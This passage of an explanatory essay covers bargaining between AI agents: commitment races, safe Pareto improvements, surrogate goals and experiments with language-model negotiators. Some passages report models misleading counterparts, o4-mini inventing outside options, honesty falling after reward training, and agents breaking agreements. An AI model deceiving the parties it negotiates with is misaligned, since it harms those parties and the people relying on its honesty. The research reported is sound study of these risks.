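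A could try to avoid conflict by making its commitment conditional, demanding 60 unless it finds that B has made an incompatible commitment. But this gives B a reason to ask for more, as does a program that concedes after reading its opponent's demand. DiGiovanni thinks that an AI might therefore keep its demand unconditional.

An agent might even choose not to learn what its opponent has demanded. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers an agent that wants to follow a sophisticated strategy but cannot yet commit to it credibly. Its opponent gains from rushing into a high demand only if the agent will see that demand and adjust, so the agent may avoid information about the opponent until it can commit. If the opponent does the same, neither can adjust to the other.

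Commitments can also lead to conflict when agents can read each other's code. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, and slot 2 is worth 1 and 3. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth nothing. Each assistant submits a program that can read the other's. Suppose each assistant expects the other's program to insist on the slot its own owner prefers unless it faces a program that never yields. Each assistant's best response is then to submit a program that never yields. If both reason this way, one program always picks slot 1 and the other always picks slot 2, regardless of the other's code, so the meeting does not happen.

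### Making failure less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, and sometimes better off, whatever strategies they started with. It does not require them to agree on a fair division. They still bargain as if conflict would do as much damage as before, but arrange for it to do less if it happens.

One way to do this is with a *surrogate goal*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent withdraws from a local market. Bob could have made his agent care about Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it cares about the advertisements.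 Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent withdraw. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

If the agent cares exactly as much about the surrogate as about real harm, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate, so that Alice can win the same concession with a slightly cheaper threat to burn money. Making that threat cheaper still could compensate her for the risk that the agent is only pretending to care.

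The second main example is *simulated conflict*. The parties make their usual demands, but if these are incompatible, they honour the result of a simulated war. In the earlier dispute over 100 units, the parties could replace the war with a lottery that has the same odds, and each side would avoid losing 10 units to fighting. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

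The substitute does not have to be peaceful. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs disagree over which values to give a successor. One demands half the influence over those values, and the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will try to seize control without using the device. That outcome would still be terrible, but better for both than the device being triggered.

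### When would each side agree?

A party may worry that offering to soften a conflict will encourage the other side to push harder. The parties may also insist on different substitutes for conflict, which gives them something new to fight about. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask when self-interested players would each choose to soften conflict anyway. They study *renegotiation programs*, which work as follows:

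1. Each program contains a default, which is the program its owner would otherwise have submitted.
2. If the other program does not renegotiate, the program follows its default.
3. If the other program does renegotiate, the program works out what the two defaults would do to each other.
4. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, they carry it out. Otherwise they play as their defaults would have played against each other.

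In the meeting example, both programs could still insist on their owner's favourite slot but name slot 3 as the fallback.

The main assumption is that nobody punishes renegotiation. A must be certain that if the two programs fail to agree on an improvement, B's program will treat A's program exactly as it would have treated A's default program. A then cannot lose by renegotiating, because its result will be at least as good as its default result.

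The players still have to find the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on what the other program would accept, and a fixed rule picks one from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if no player can gain without another losing. Under a similar assumption about punishment, they prove that players have no reason to avoid programs that together guarantee each player at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this guarantee is 1 for each player, the value of slot 3. In the game with demands for 60 or 40, it is 40, so two demands for 60 would leave each agent with at least 40 instead of 20.

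The guarantee stops at 40 because B gets 40 by conceding to A's demand for 60, so B gains nothing by holding out for the fallback. If A offered a fallback worth more than 40, B might refuse to concede in order to get it.

The proof has gaps that matter for real disputes. It assumes that the players commit independently, so it does not directly cover a race in which one player commits first and announces it. It also requires each player to be able to verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. In a later agenda, DiGiovanni adds that the procedure needs reworking because it offers its fallback even to a program that bargains harder in response. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but the agenda leaves the formal check for later work.

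### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

People with good insurance may take more risks, and agents that expect a soft landing may demand more. The game with two demands shows how costly this could be. If conflict is worth 30 to each agent instead of 20, demanding 60 yields 60 − 30*q*, which equals 50 − 10*q* when *q* is 1/2. The agents then clash in a quarter of cases. The table compares their average payoffs with what they would get if they went on demanding 60 a third of the time:

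| Value of a clash to each agent | Chance that each demands 60, after adjusting | Average payoff if demands adjust | Average payoff if demands stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/3 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| 30 | 1/2 | 45.0 | 47.8 |
| 40 | 1 | 40.0 | 48.9 |

When an agent gets 40 from a clash, demanding 60 never leaves it worse off than demanding 40 and sometimes leaves it better off. If both agents therefore demand 60, they clash every time and get less than they did when clashes were ruinous. A safe Pareto improvement is safe only for a given set of original strategies, and agents can change those strategies if they expect to use one.

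DiGiovanni proposes two conditions that might prevent this. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part in the arrangement, so the counterpart loses nothing by joining. Under *foreknowledge independence*, an agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not take part.

The first condition allows the outcome in the bottom row of the table. An agent could demand 60 from every opponent because it expects most of them to accept a fallback. Its demand would not depend on whether a particular opponent took part, but an opponent that refused the fallback could face a real fight that it would otherwise have avoided. The second condition rules this out, but it is harder to satisfy because it restricts decisions that an agent or its developers make long before any dispute. DiGiovanni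 considers it an open question which condition is needed.

Surrogate goals offer a more concrete reply, provided that the agent has its surrogate goal before its demands are chosen. Suppose Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal and then lets the agent choose its demands. The agent dislikes losing the surrogate as much as Bob would dislike real harm, so it still values a clash at 20 and has no reason to demand more. Only Bob benefits from a less harmful clash. If Bob instead sets the demands himself, knowing that the surrogate will protect him, he has good reason to raise them.

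Another approach improves all the outcomes together, so that the incentives stay the same. *Token games*, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes, are one way to do it. The players agree to settle their dispute by playing a substitute game and commit to real actions that depend on its result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, extend the idea to players who can also pay each other, and give this example, another version of Chicken:

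| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This halves every difference between payoffs, so a player who would have dared in the original game should still dare. Yet nobody is worse off in any outcome. If both players "dare" in the token game, they draw lots and actually crash only five times in twelve. The extra value in the second row comes from an action by the second player that gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose it alone, but with a promise of payment, the players can use it and share the 8.

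The game with demands for 60 or 40 has no spare value of this sort, because three of its four outcomes already share out the full 100. By Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorem, payments between A and B cannot produce a safe improvement there, but money from outside can. A and B could sell an investor a security that pays 60 if both of them demand 60, and nothing otherwise. If both did demand 60, they would divide the 100 peacefully, pay the investor 60 and keep 20 each, the same as a fight would have left them. An investor who expects a clash in 1/9 of cases would pay up to 6.7 for the security. Each agent's share of that price is 3.3, which raises its average payoff from 46.7 to 50. The investor must have no influence over the agents, and the agents must not make commitments before the sale that drive up the price.

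Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made token games useful far more often. But it also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to adopt, since they could then bargain over who pays.

### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

This helps only if developers can get an agent to treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 threat scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the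 same amount of its own money instead. The model has to decide whether to give in.

Some models never gave in to any threat, so identical responses from them would be trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to harmful ones. To make the test informative, the researchers' standard prompt encouraged more varied responses and told models to ignore threats to do things nobody minds, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

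They compared three main ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- *Simple prompting* explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
- The *three-step method* asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If so, a second prompt asks it to rewrite the threat as the corresponding harmful one. A third prompt then presents the rewritten scenario as an ordinary case, without mentioning surrogate goals.
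- *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on examples in which it answers surrogate threats as it would have answered harmful ones.

The three steps take place in separate conversations because a model that knows the threat is only to burn money may see that its user would suffer no harm, and refuse more readily. If the first two steps work perfectly, the third cannot reveal that the threat was only to burn money. The researchers also tried the three-step method with a model fine-tuned to rewrite threats.

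To measure success, Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 valid answers per scenario. They compared how often the original model gave in to the harmful threat with how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate, squared the difference, and averaged over scenarios. Small samples inflate this number. If the true rate of giving in were 50% in both cases, two sets of 20 answers would still produce an average squared difference of 0.025, as if the true rates were about 16 percentage points apart. They corrected for this noise, so their estimates can fall slightly below zero when the responses match closely.

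Fine-tuning matched the responses best, the three-step method did almost as well, and simple prompting did much worse. The order was the same for all the models. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning used 69 of the 101 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. It worked better with the model's own answers than with answers from the stronger GPT-4.

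A surrogate goal should affect only how the agent responds to threats. Bob would not want an agent that spends his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers therefore wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, and checked how much each method changed the model's choices:

| Method | Typical change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | 1 to 5, depending on the model |
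| Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | A little over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 |
| Simple prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | More than 10 |

Simple prompting considerably changed responses to ordinary harmful threats, while fine-tuning and the three-step method left them almost unchanged. Neither of the latter two had much, if any, effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but not GPT-4's. The three-step method had the fewest side effects across all these checks, and Oesterheld and colleagues favour it overall.

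The models are from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era, and the fine-tuning was done in April 2024. Current models might follow a simple prompt much better, so the figures are mainly evidence about method. The advantage of separating the steps could last longer, because it does not depend on a model ignoring information it has. The outer structure is also a short program that an opponent could inspect, but the opponent would still need to trust the language model to recognise and rewrite threats correctly.

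However, the experiment does not test bargaining, because the agents only answer written threats and nobody plays Alice. It cannot show whether a live opponent would believe in the surrogate goal, switch to the harmless threat, or demand more because of the goal. The agents also have only two possible responses. A real business could answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones, but it has no obvious equivalent response to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would be closer to what Bob needs to know.

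### Do models commit rashly?

Surrogate goals and renegotiation are of little use to an agent that has already made an incompatible commitment. An AI might make such a commitment in haste, or its developers might build one in by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. This is generally a sensible precaution, but it would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when it could not reach anyone.

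In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk announced plans to test current models for such mistakes. Some tests would check whether a model endorses an irreversible commitment that rules out a safe Pareto improvement, including when a user asks for one, or fails to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where it would clearly help. Others would examine the reasoning behind these choices, such as whether the model misunderstands the concept, is overconfident about disputed theory, or decides without gathering information it had time to get. The researchers plan to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents.

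According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk had posted a brief report on its first tests by the middle of the year and was building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about these improvements, though limited staff capacity was slowing the work. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) covers the workflow, the next steps and what should count as an unambiguous failure. No failure rates for current models seem to be public yet, so we don't know how readily these models would lock themselves in.

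Limited evidence suggests that training for profit could push models towards firmer demands. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to negotiate. The share of messages containing phrases such as "final offer" and "non-negotiable" rose from 3 to 23 percent in a test based on Craigslist sales, and from 2 to 43 percent in a job negotiation. The models usually stayed polite, and their statements were not binding. But if an environment enforced every "final offer", two agents with this habit could easily lock in incompatible demands.

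### Learning when to commit

Agents are safer from such accidents when a commitment takes effect only if everyone accepts it, as with a contract. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies how agents could learn to use commitments of this kind. Each agent proposes an action for itself, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the proposed actions; otherwise, all the agents choose freely. These commitments fix actions but don't change rewards, unlike the payment contracts that Christoffersen and colleagues gave to learning programs.

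The agents were reinforcement-learning programs, not language models. Each learned what to propose, when to commit and what to do without a deal. In learning what to propose, it took into account how its proposals affected the others' willingness to commit. In one version, training also penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without a deal.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and they stopped cooperating without a deal. They also learned to reject a plan in which they would cooperate and the other would defect. Agents that learned separately, and agents using the payment contracts, ended up defecting. The payment contracts may have done worse because Zhu and colleagues did not design a range of contracts specifically for this game.

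A harder test used a game in which no single round offers a deal that both agents prefer. If they choose different actions, one gains 2 points and the other loses 1, and if they choose the same action, both get nothing. Commitments lasting one round don't help, because one agent would have to agree to a loss. When Zhu and colleagues allowed commitments over several rounds, the agents learned to take turns, and each gained a net 1 point every two rounds. In a public goods game, groups of up to ten agents accepted more than 99 percent of joint proposals when training included the penalty for bad proposals.

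Requiring everyone's consent does not settle how to divide the gains, and these experiments contain little conflict over that division. For instance, taking turns splits the gains almost equally whoever goes first. The experiments also don't let any agent bind itself alone, so they cannot show whether agents that had learned to make joint commitments would still choose them when a unilateral demand might win a larger share.

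## What happens when agents hide their strength or outside options?

A and B again have to divide 100 units, and a fight would cost each of them 10. This time only B knows how strong it is. With probability *q*, B is strong and would win a fight with probability 0.7. Otherwise it is weak and would win with probability 0.3. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

A strong B expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, and a weak B expects 30 − 10 = 20. If B accepts any offer that is at least as good as fighting, A has two offers worth considering:

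| A offers B | If B is strong | If B is weak | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | 40 |
| 20 | B fights, A expects 20 | B accepts, A keeps 80 | 80 − 60*q* |

The low offer is a gamble that gives A more on average when 80 − 60*q* is more than 40, which means when *q* is below 2/3. The two then fight whenever B is strong, which happens with probability *q*. At even odds, for example, A averages 50 instead of 40 by gambling, and half of all disputes end in a fight that destroys 20 units. The risk of conflict is highest when *q* is just under 2/3, because A still gambles even though B is probably strong. Above 2/3, A offers 60 and they don't fight.

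A is acting reasonably given what it knows. If it could see B's strength, it would offer 60 to a strong B and 20 to a weak one, and they would never fight. But A can't learn B's strength by asking, because a weak B would also claim to be strong.

Making conflict less damaging can encourage the gamble. Suppose *q* is 0.7, so A offers 60 and avoids war. The parties then agree to replace war with a substitute that reduces each side's payoff by 5 instead of 10. A strong B now holds out for 65, which would leave A with 35. If A offers 25 instead, a weak B accepts, a strong B fights, and A averages 40. A therefore gambles, and 70 percent of disputes end in a clash, where none did before. A is no better off than it was, a strong B gains 5, and a weak B gets 25 instead of 60.

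### When no procedure can guarantee a deal

A different bargaining procedure might do better than a single offer, but there are limits. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known one in 1983. Suppose a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, and either one might value it more. Then no voluntary procedure can ensure that they trade exactly when trade would benefit both, unless an outsider puts in money.

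It is hard to give both sides a reason to be honest. Suppose the item is worth 8 to the buyer and costs the seller 5. The buyer has no reason to understate its value if it pays 5, the lowest value it could report without losing the trade. The seller has no reason to overstate its cost if it receives 8, the highest cost it could report without losing the trade. But then the seller receives 3 more than the buyer pays, and somebody has to cover the difference.

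The dispute between A and B has a similar limit. If a procedure guarantees peace, a weak B can claim to be strong and collect a strong B's share. The procedure must therefore give every B at least 60 on average, which leaves A with at most 40. If A fought instead, it would expect 20*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 − 40*q*, which is more than 40 when *q* is below 1/2. So if A thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong, no voluntary procedure can rule out war unless somebody can check B's strength or add money. When *q* is between 1/2 and 2/3, a mediator could keep the peace by fixing the split at 60 for B and 40 for A, but if A controlled the only offer, it would still offer B less than 60 and risk war.

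### Hidden demand

Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu's supply-chain test, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, contains a milder version of A's gamble. A seller that makes goods for 30 each bargains with a buyer that resells them for 60. The buyer expects demand of about 80 units or about 40, and only the buyer knows which. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Both know how much each round of delay costs them.

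In the theoretical benchmark, a seller who moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts. A low-demand buyer rejects it and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. If the seller's gamble fails, the seller reaches a deal one round later, whereas a failed gamble by A would have led to war.

Nine models took part in 9,840 negotiations. In the 2,160 that make up the main self-play test, they agreed 98.9 percent of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the benchmark. Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two levels of demand, rather than making the offers that theory recommends. In this game, a halfway offer mostly delays agreement. In the dispute over 100 units, a halfway offer of 40 would have the faults of both sensible offers, because a strong B would still fight and a weak B would get 20 more than it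 needs.

A high-demand buyer can gain by posing as a low-demand one, but on average these buyers bluffed this way in only 13.8 percent of their turns. Low-demand buyers tried to make their true position clear in 64.7 percent of theirs. The high-demand buyers bluffed least when they were impatient, which is when theory predicts they should bluff most.

Weaker models made a more basic mistake, accepting losing contracts even though Liang and Xu had told the agents to reject any that would lose them money. The three models in the lowest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Most of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that did not reason step by step. But when the strongest models from different companies negotiated with each other, three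 of the 1,440 deals lost money, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. An agent in a dispute must likewise know its own conflict payoff to judge an offer.

### Lying about a price

Miceli-Barone and colleagues looked more closely at deception in their grocery test. They told both reservation prices to both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither. When neither was told, each agent knew only its own price and the range of the other's. They ran each version 80 times with each of five models. One of the five, GPT-5.2, also rated the honesty of each informed agent. It saw the true prices and gave scores from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for being helpful even against the agent's own interest. A score of 2 meant the agent withheld information without lying.

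When only one side knew both prices, its average honesty score was between 1.0 and 1.3, depending on the model and role. These agents seldom lied outright but often made misleading claims. On a similar scale for credulity, the uninformed agents scored between 2.3 and 2.7, slightly more trusting than neutral. Yet with every model, the informed side conceded so much that the uninformed side took more than half of the surplus. The uninformed side's share averaged 58 to 70 percent as the buyer and 62 to 68 percent as the seller.

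An informed rice seller can give way like this and still gain, because any price above its cost is better than no sale. A strong B would do worse by accepting less than 60 than by fighting. If A opened with an ambitious demand, B might give way as these sellers did, avoiding a war at its own expense, or it might hold firm, which could start one. The grocery test doesn't show which would happen.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for the share of the surplus it won. Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45 percent of the surplus, and training the seller raised it by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the method. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 points for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. With one method, the trained seller's average price was higher than the goods were worth to the buyer, so the untrained buyer lost money.

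After the researchers trained a model by having it play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides' total gains fell by up to 14 percent of the surplus. In one example, the trained model's messages were as bland as the original's, but its price offers had moved beyond what the other side could accept. A developer who read only the messages could miss this change.

Agents can also lie about what they would do without a deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of bargaining by several OpenAI models, found that some of them invented outside options to strengthen their position, o4-mini most of all. In the dispute over 100 units, B would be telling the same kind of lie if it were weak but said it expected to win.

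### Does it help to reveal more?

If secrets cause bargaining to fail, revealing them should help. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each playing against copies of itself. They used three kinds of market:

- In *trade*, two agents exchange goods that they value differently.
- In *bargaining*, a buyer and a seller agree on a price for one item, using two, four or six messages.
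- In an *auction*, three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same moment and cannot revise it. The rules pair the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and a pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

Each market came in three versions. Under *least* information, agents knew their own values or costs but not the other side's. *Coarse* information added a hint, such as how the other side ranked the goods or whether any price would suit both. *Full* information gave the exact figures. These are some of the results:

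| | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, share of possible gains: GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade, share of possible gains: Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Bargaining, agreement rate: GPT-5.1, four messages | 70% | 93.3% |
| Bargaining, agreement rate: Grok 4.7, six messages | 80% | 100% |
| Auction, share of possible gains: Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, share of possible gains: Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

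In the bargaining game, full information helped GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 agree but made their deals much less equal. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal from 1 for an equal split to 0 for a split that gave one side everything, so a 95–5 split scores 0.19. The average score among agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.89 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7. When only one offer was possible, GPT-5.1 sellers with full information took 97.3 percent of the gains if they made the offer and 0.4 percent if the buyer did. Similarly, if A knew B's strength, it would offer B just enough to prevent a fight.

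Trades failed in the auctions because agents used the extra information to make tougher demands. With full information, sellers on all ten models asked for more above their costs, and buyers on nine of the models bid further below their values. Buyers then bid less than sellers asked even when both could have gained from a trade, most often when the possible gains were large. As in the dispute where A and B each lock in a demand for 60, nobody could revise a price after seeing the other side's. Revealing strength could therefore cause conflict if each side responds by demanding the most that the other would accept.

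Some of the losses in trade had a similar cause. With GPT-6 Sol, when the agent that spoke second had more room to gain at the other's expense, full information raised the second speaker's gains by 11.1 percent of the maximum total but lowered its partner's by 22.5 percent. Full information was more useful when a good exchange was hard to find. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, it raised the total gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's about the same. The size of these effects is uncertain because the error estimates cover differences between markets but not variation in a model's behaviour from run to run.

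### Openness without commitment

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) uses a game with a harsher penalty for failure. Two agents share a supply of resources, which each needs for its private projects. Each can send up to five messages before they place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, both agents get nothing that round.

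To find out how much of the trouble came from secrecy, the researchers showed each agent the other's full list of projects before they talked. They ran 120 of these games, with four rounds in each, pairing Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini:

| | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds lost because orders exceeded supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | 79.6% | 85.3% |
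| Rounds that reached the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Poor but workable plans that the pair repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds in which an agent abandoned an agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

The benefit was greatest when the agents' goals conflicted most and they kept the same partner. In that setting, the share of lost rounds fell from 11.2 to 3.8 percent. But the agents also settled on a plan early, were more reluctant to improve it, and broke their agreements almost as often as before. Yao and colleagues think the models often lose track of what they have agreed, although the researchers have not fully separated this from deliberate cheating. In either case, knowing what the other side needs does not make it keep its word, so a binding contract might still be useful.

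### What hidden strength would add

These four studies concern hidden values, costs and needs, and the agents lose at most a trade, some time or one round's reward. They show that language models mislead each other when doing so seems to benefit them, and that more information can make the models either more cooperative or more demanding. The studies are much weaker evidence about hidden capabilities, partly because the stakes are lower.

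When strength is hidden, a rejected offer is also evidence that a war would go badly. Suppose *q*, the probability that B is strong, is 0.7. Before making an offer, A expects a war with B to be worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32. But a weak B accepts the low offer and only a strong B fights, so a war that follows a rejection is worth only 20 to A. The low offer is therefore worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 on average, less than the 40 that A can have in peace. If A used 32 as the value of a war after a rejection, it would get 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 32 = 46.4 and make the low offer by mistake, which would lead to war if B were strong. It would go on making this mistake until *q* reached about 0.78, when it should stop making the low offer at 2/3.

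A model could do well in all the price tests and still misjudge when to risk a fight, because in those tests an agent without a deal gets zero whatever the other side was hiding.

Experiments in which language models hide fighting strength are rare. The closest seems to be the war game in Ricci's *Age of LLM* (2026). Two models start from mirrored positions on a small map, and each can see only part of it. They collect resources, build units and try to destroy each other's base. A player can also win with a nuclear bomb, which needs 25 units of uranium, and neither player ever sees the other's stock. If both launch in the same turn, both lose. The players can exchange messages and offer a three-turn ceasefire, a peace that ends the match as a draw, or the surrender of one side.

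Fifteen models played 54 matches, and a nuclear strike decided 85 percent of them. Only one match ended in an agreed peace, even though the models sent many messages and proposals. The scoring may explain this more simply than secrecy about weapons does. A win is worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a defeat 0. If we ignore mutual destruction, a player with an even chance of winning averages 1.5 points by fighting on and gets only 1 from peace. Any player with more than a one in three chance of winning should refuse peace, and in an ordinary match at least one side has such a chance. So there is no bargaining range for peace unless mutual destruction is fairly likely, even if both sides know everything.

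Surrender is a better test of hidden strength. The side that surrenders gets 0.5 points and the other gets 3, so both can gain if the weaker side's chance of winning is below one in six. But neither side can see the other's uranium, so the stronger side has to convince the weaker side that the weaker side's position is hopeless. Ricci did not run the same game with the stocks visible, so we can't tell how many more players would have surrendered if they had seen them. The matches also varied because the rules changed several times along the way and some models met easier opponents than others.

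*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied war with much simpler rules and no secret strength. In each period, two agents chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being attacked while doing nothing. War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games and in 42.5 percent of games where the agents could send nonbinding public messages. Because the agents had no strength to hide, this does not show whether talk would still help if a weak side could pretend to be strong. Chupilkin names asymmetric information and shifting power among the possible extensions.

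### Revealing a secret only on conditions

The problem sometimes disappears if B can prove its strength. Suppose a strong B could expect 70 units after giving proof, because A and B would then share the 20 units they saved by not fighting. Every strong B would give proof, so A would conclude that a B without proof was weak. Either way, A would know B's strength and could avoid a war.

But proving strength can also reveal a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country whose army has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who came to measure the army would also learn where the weak point was. Suppose, for illustration, that if A made a sneak attack on the right place, A would gain 5 units and B would lose 15, while if A attacked the wrong place, A would lose 8. A would not attack on a guess, because it would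 lose 1.5 units on average. After an inspection it would attack, leaving a strong B with 70 − 15 = 55. Since B expects 60 from war, it keeps the inspectors out, and A may then gamble that B is weak.

A could promise not to use what the inspectors found, but B would have no reason to believe it. Schlegel and Sun describe the same problem in markets for information, where a buyer wants to examine a secret before paying for it but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. The lack of proof is therefore partly a commitment problem, which a binding commitment can solve.

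DiGiovanni and Clifton let each party submit a device that decides whether to reveal that party's secrets to the other and how to act on its behalf. Both decisions can depend on the other party's device. For example, B's device could admit the inspectors only if A's device would give a strong B 70 units and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, it would reveal nothing and fight. If A's device meets those conditions, a strong B gets 70 instead of 60, and A gets 30 instead of the 20 it would expect from fighting a strong B.

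This also removes the obstacle that made it impossible to guarantee peace when *q* was below 1/2. The devices act on B's verified strength, so a weak B can no longer collect a strong B's share. The parties could agree to give B 70 if it is strong and 30 if it is weak. A would then average 70 − 40*q*, which is 10 more than it expects from fighting, whatever the value of *q*.

More generally, the paper proves that the devices can support any feasible set of average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each party gets at least what it could secure if the others shared their secrets among themselves, hid them from it and acted to keep its payoff low. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the condition, even some that the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem would otherwise rule out. As with other program equilibria, the result doesn't determine which of these outcomes the parties would choose.

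Each device will reveal its private information only if the other will, which is a circular condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton resolve this by extending Oesterheld's simulating program. Their version also checks whether the other programs would reveal their information, and it occasionally reveals its own without checking.

The drawback is a small risk of exploitation. If the probability of stopping at each level is 1 percent and no party can get more than 100 units, a cheat can gain at most about 2 units on average. There is also a small chance that the program will reveal its secret to a cheat, which may matter more if the secret is a weak point.

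A party that shows its code may reveal private information stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information separate from the code for the party's strategy. Alternatively, each AI could put a copy of itself into a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only the agreed information. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. An AI that knows of a flaw its rival hasn't found in its own software might use such a box to prove that its attack works without letting the rival repair the flaw. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) analyses a commercial version, in which AI agents on secure hardware disclose information only if the parties reach an agreement, and considers what happens when the agents make mistakes.

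All of this requires more openness than current AI systems have. Zhu and colleagues object that making agents reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton share part of this concern, because a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its billions of parameters. Two systems from rival developers might then be unable to interpret each other's conditions unless the developers had planned for it together.

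## What changes when agents meet repeatedly over resources they hold?

Proving one's strength can prevent a war over what each side could win today, but it doesn't help if both sides know that the balance of power is about to shift. Suppose A and B, who hide nothing from each other, have 100 units to divide in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes all 200 units, and each side loses 10. A would win with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second, when B will make the offer.

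If A waits, a fight in the second period will be worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to it, so B will offer 20 and A will accept. The most that B can give A today is the whole of the first period's 100 units. The totals over both periods are:

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| They fight now | 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 | 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 |
| Peace, with A taking everything today | 100 + 20 = 120 | 0 + 80 = 80 |
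| A binding promise of 40 to A in the second period | 100 + 40 = 140 | 0 + 60 = 60 |

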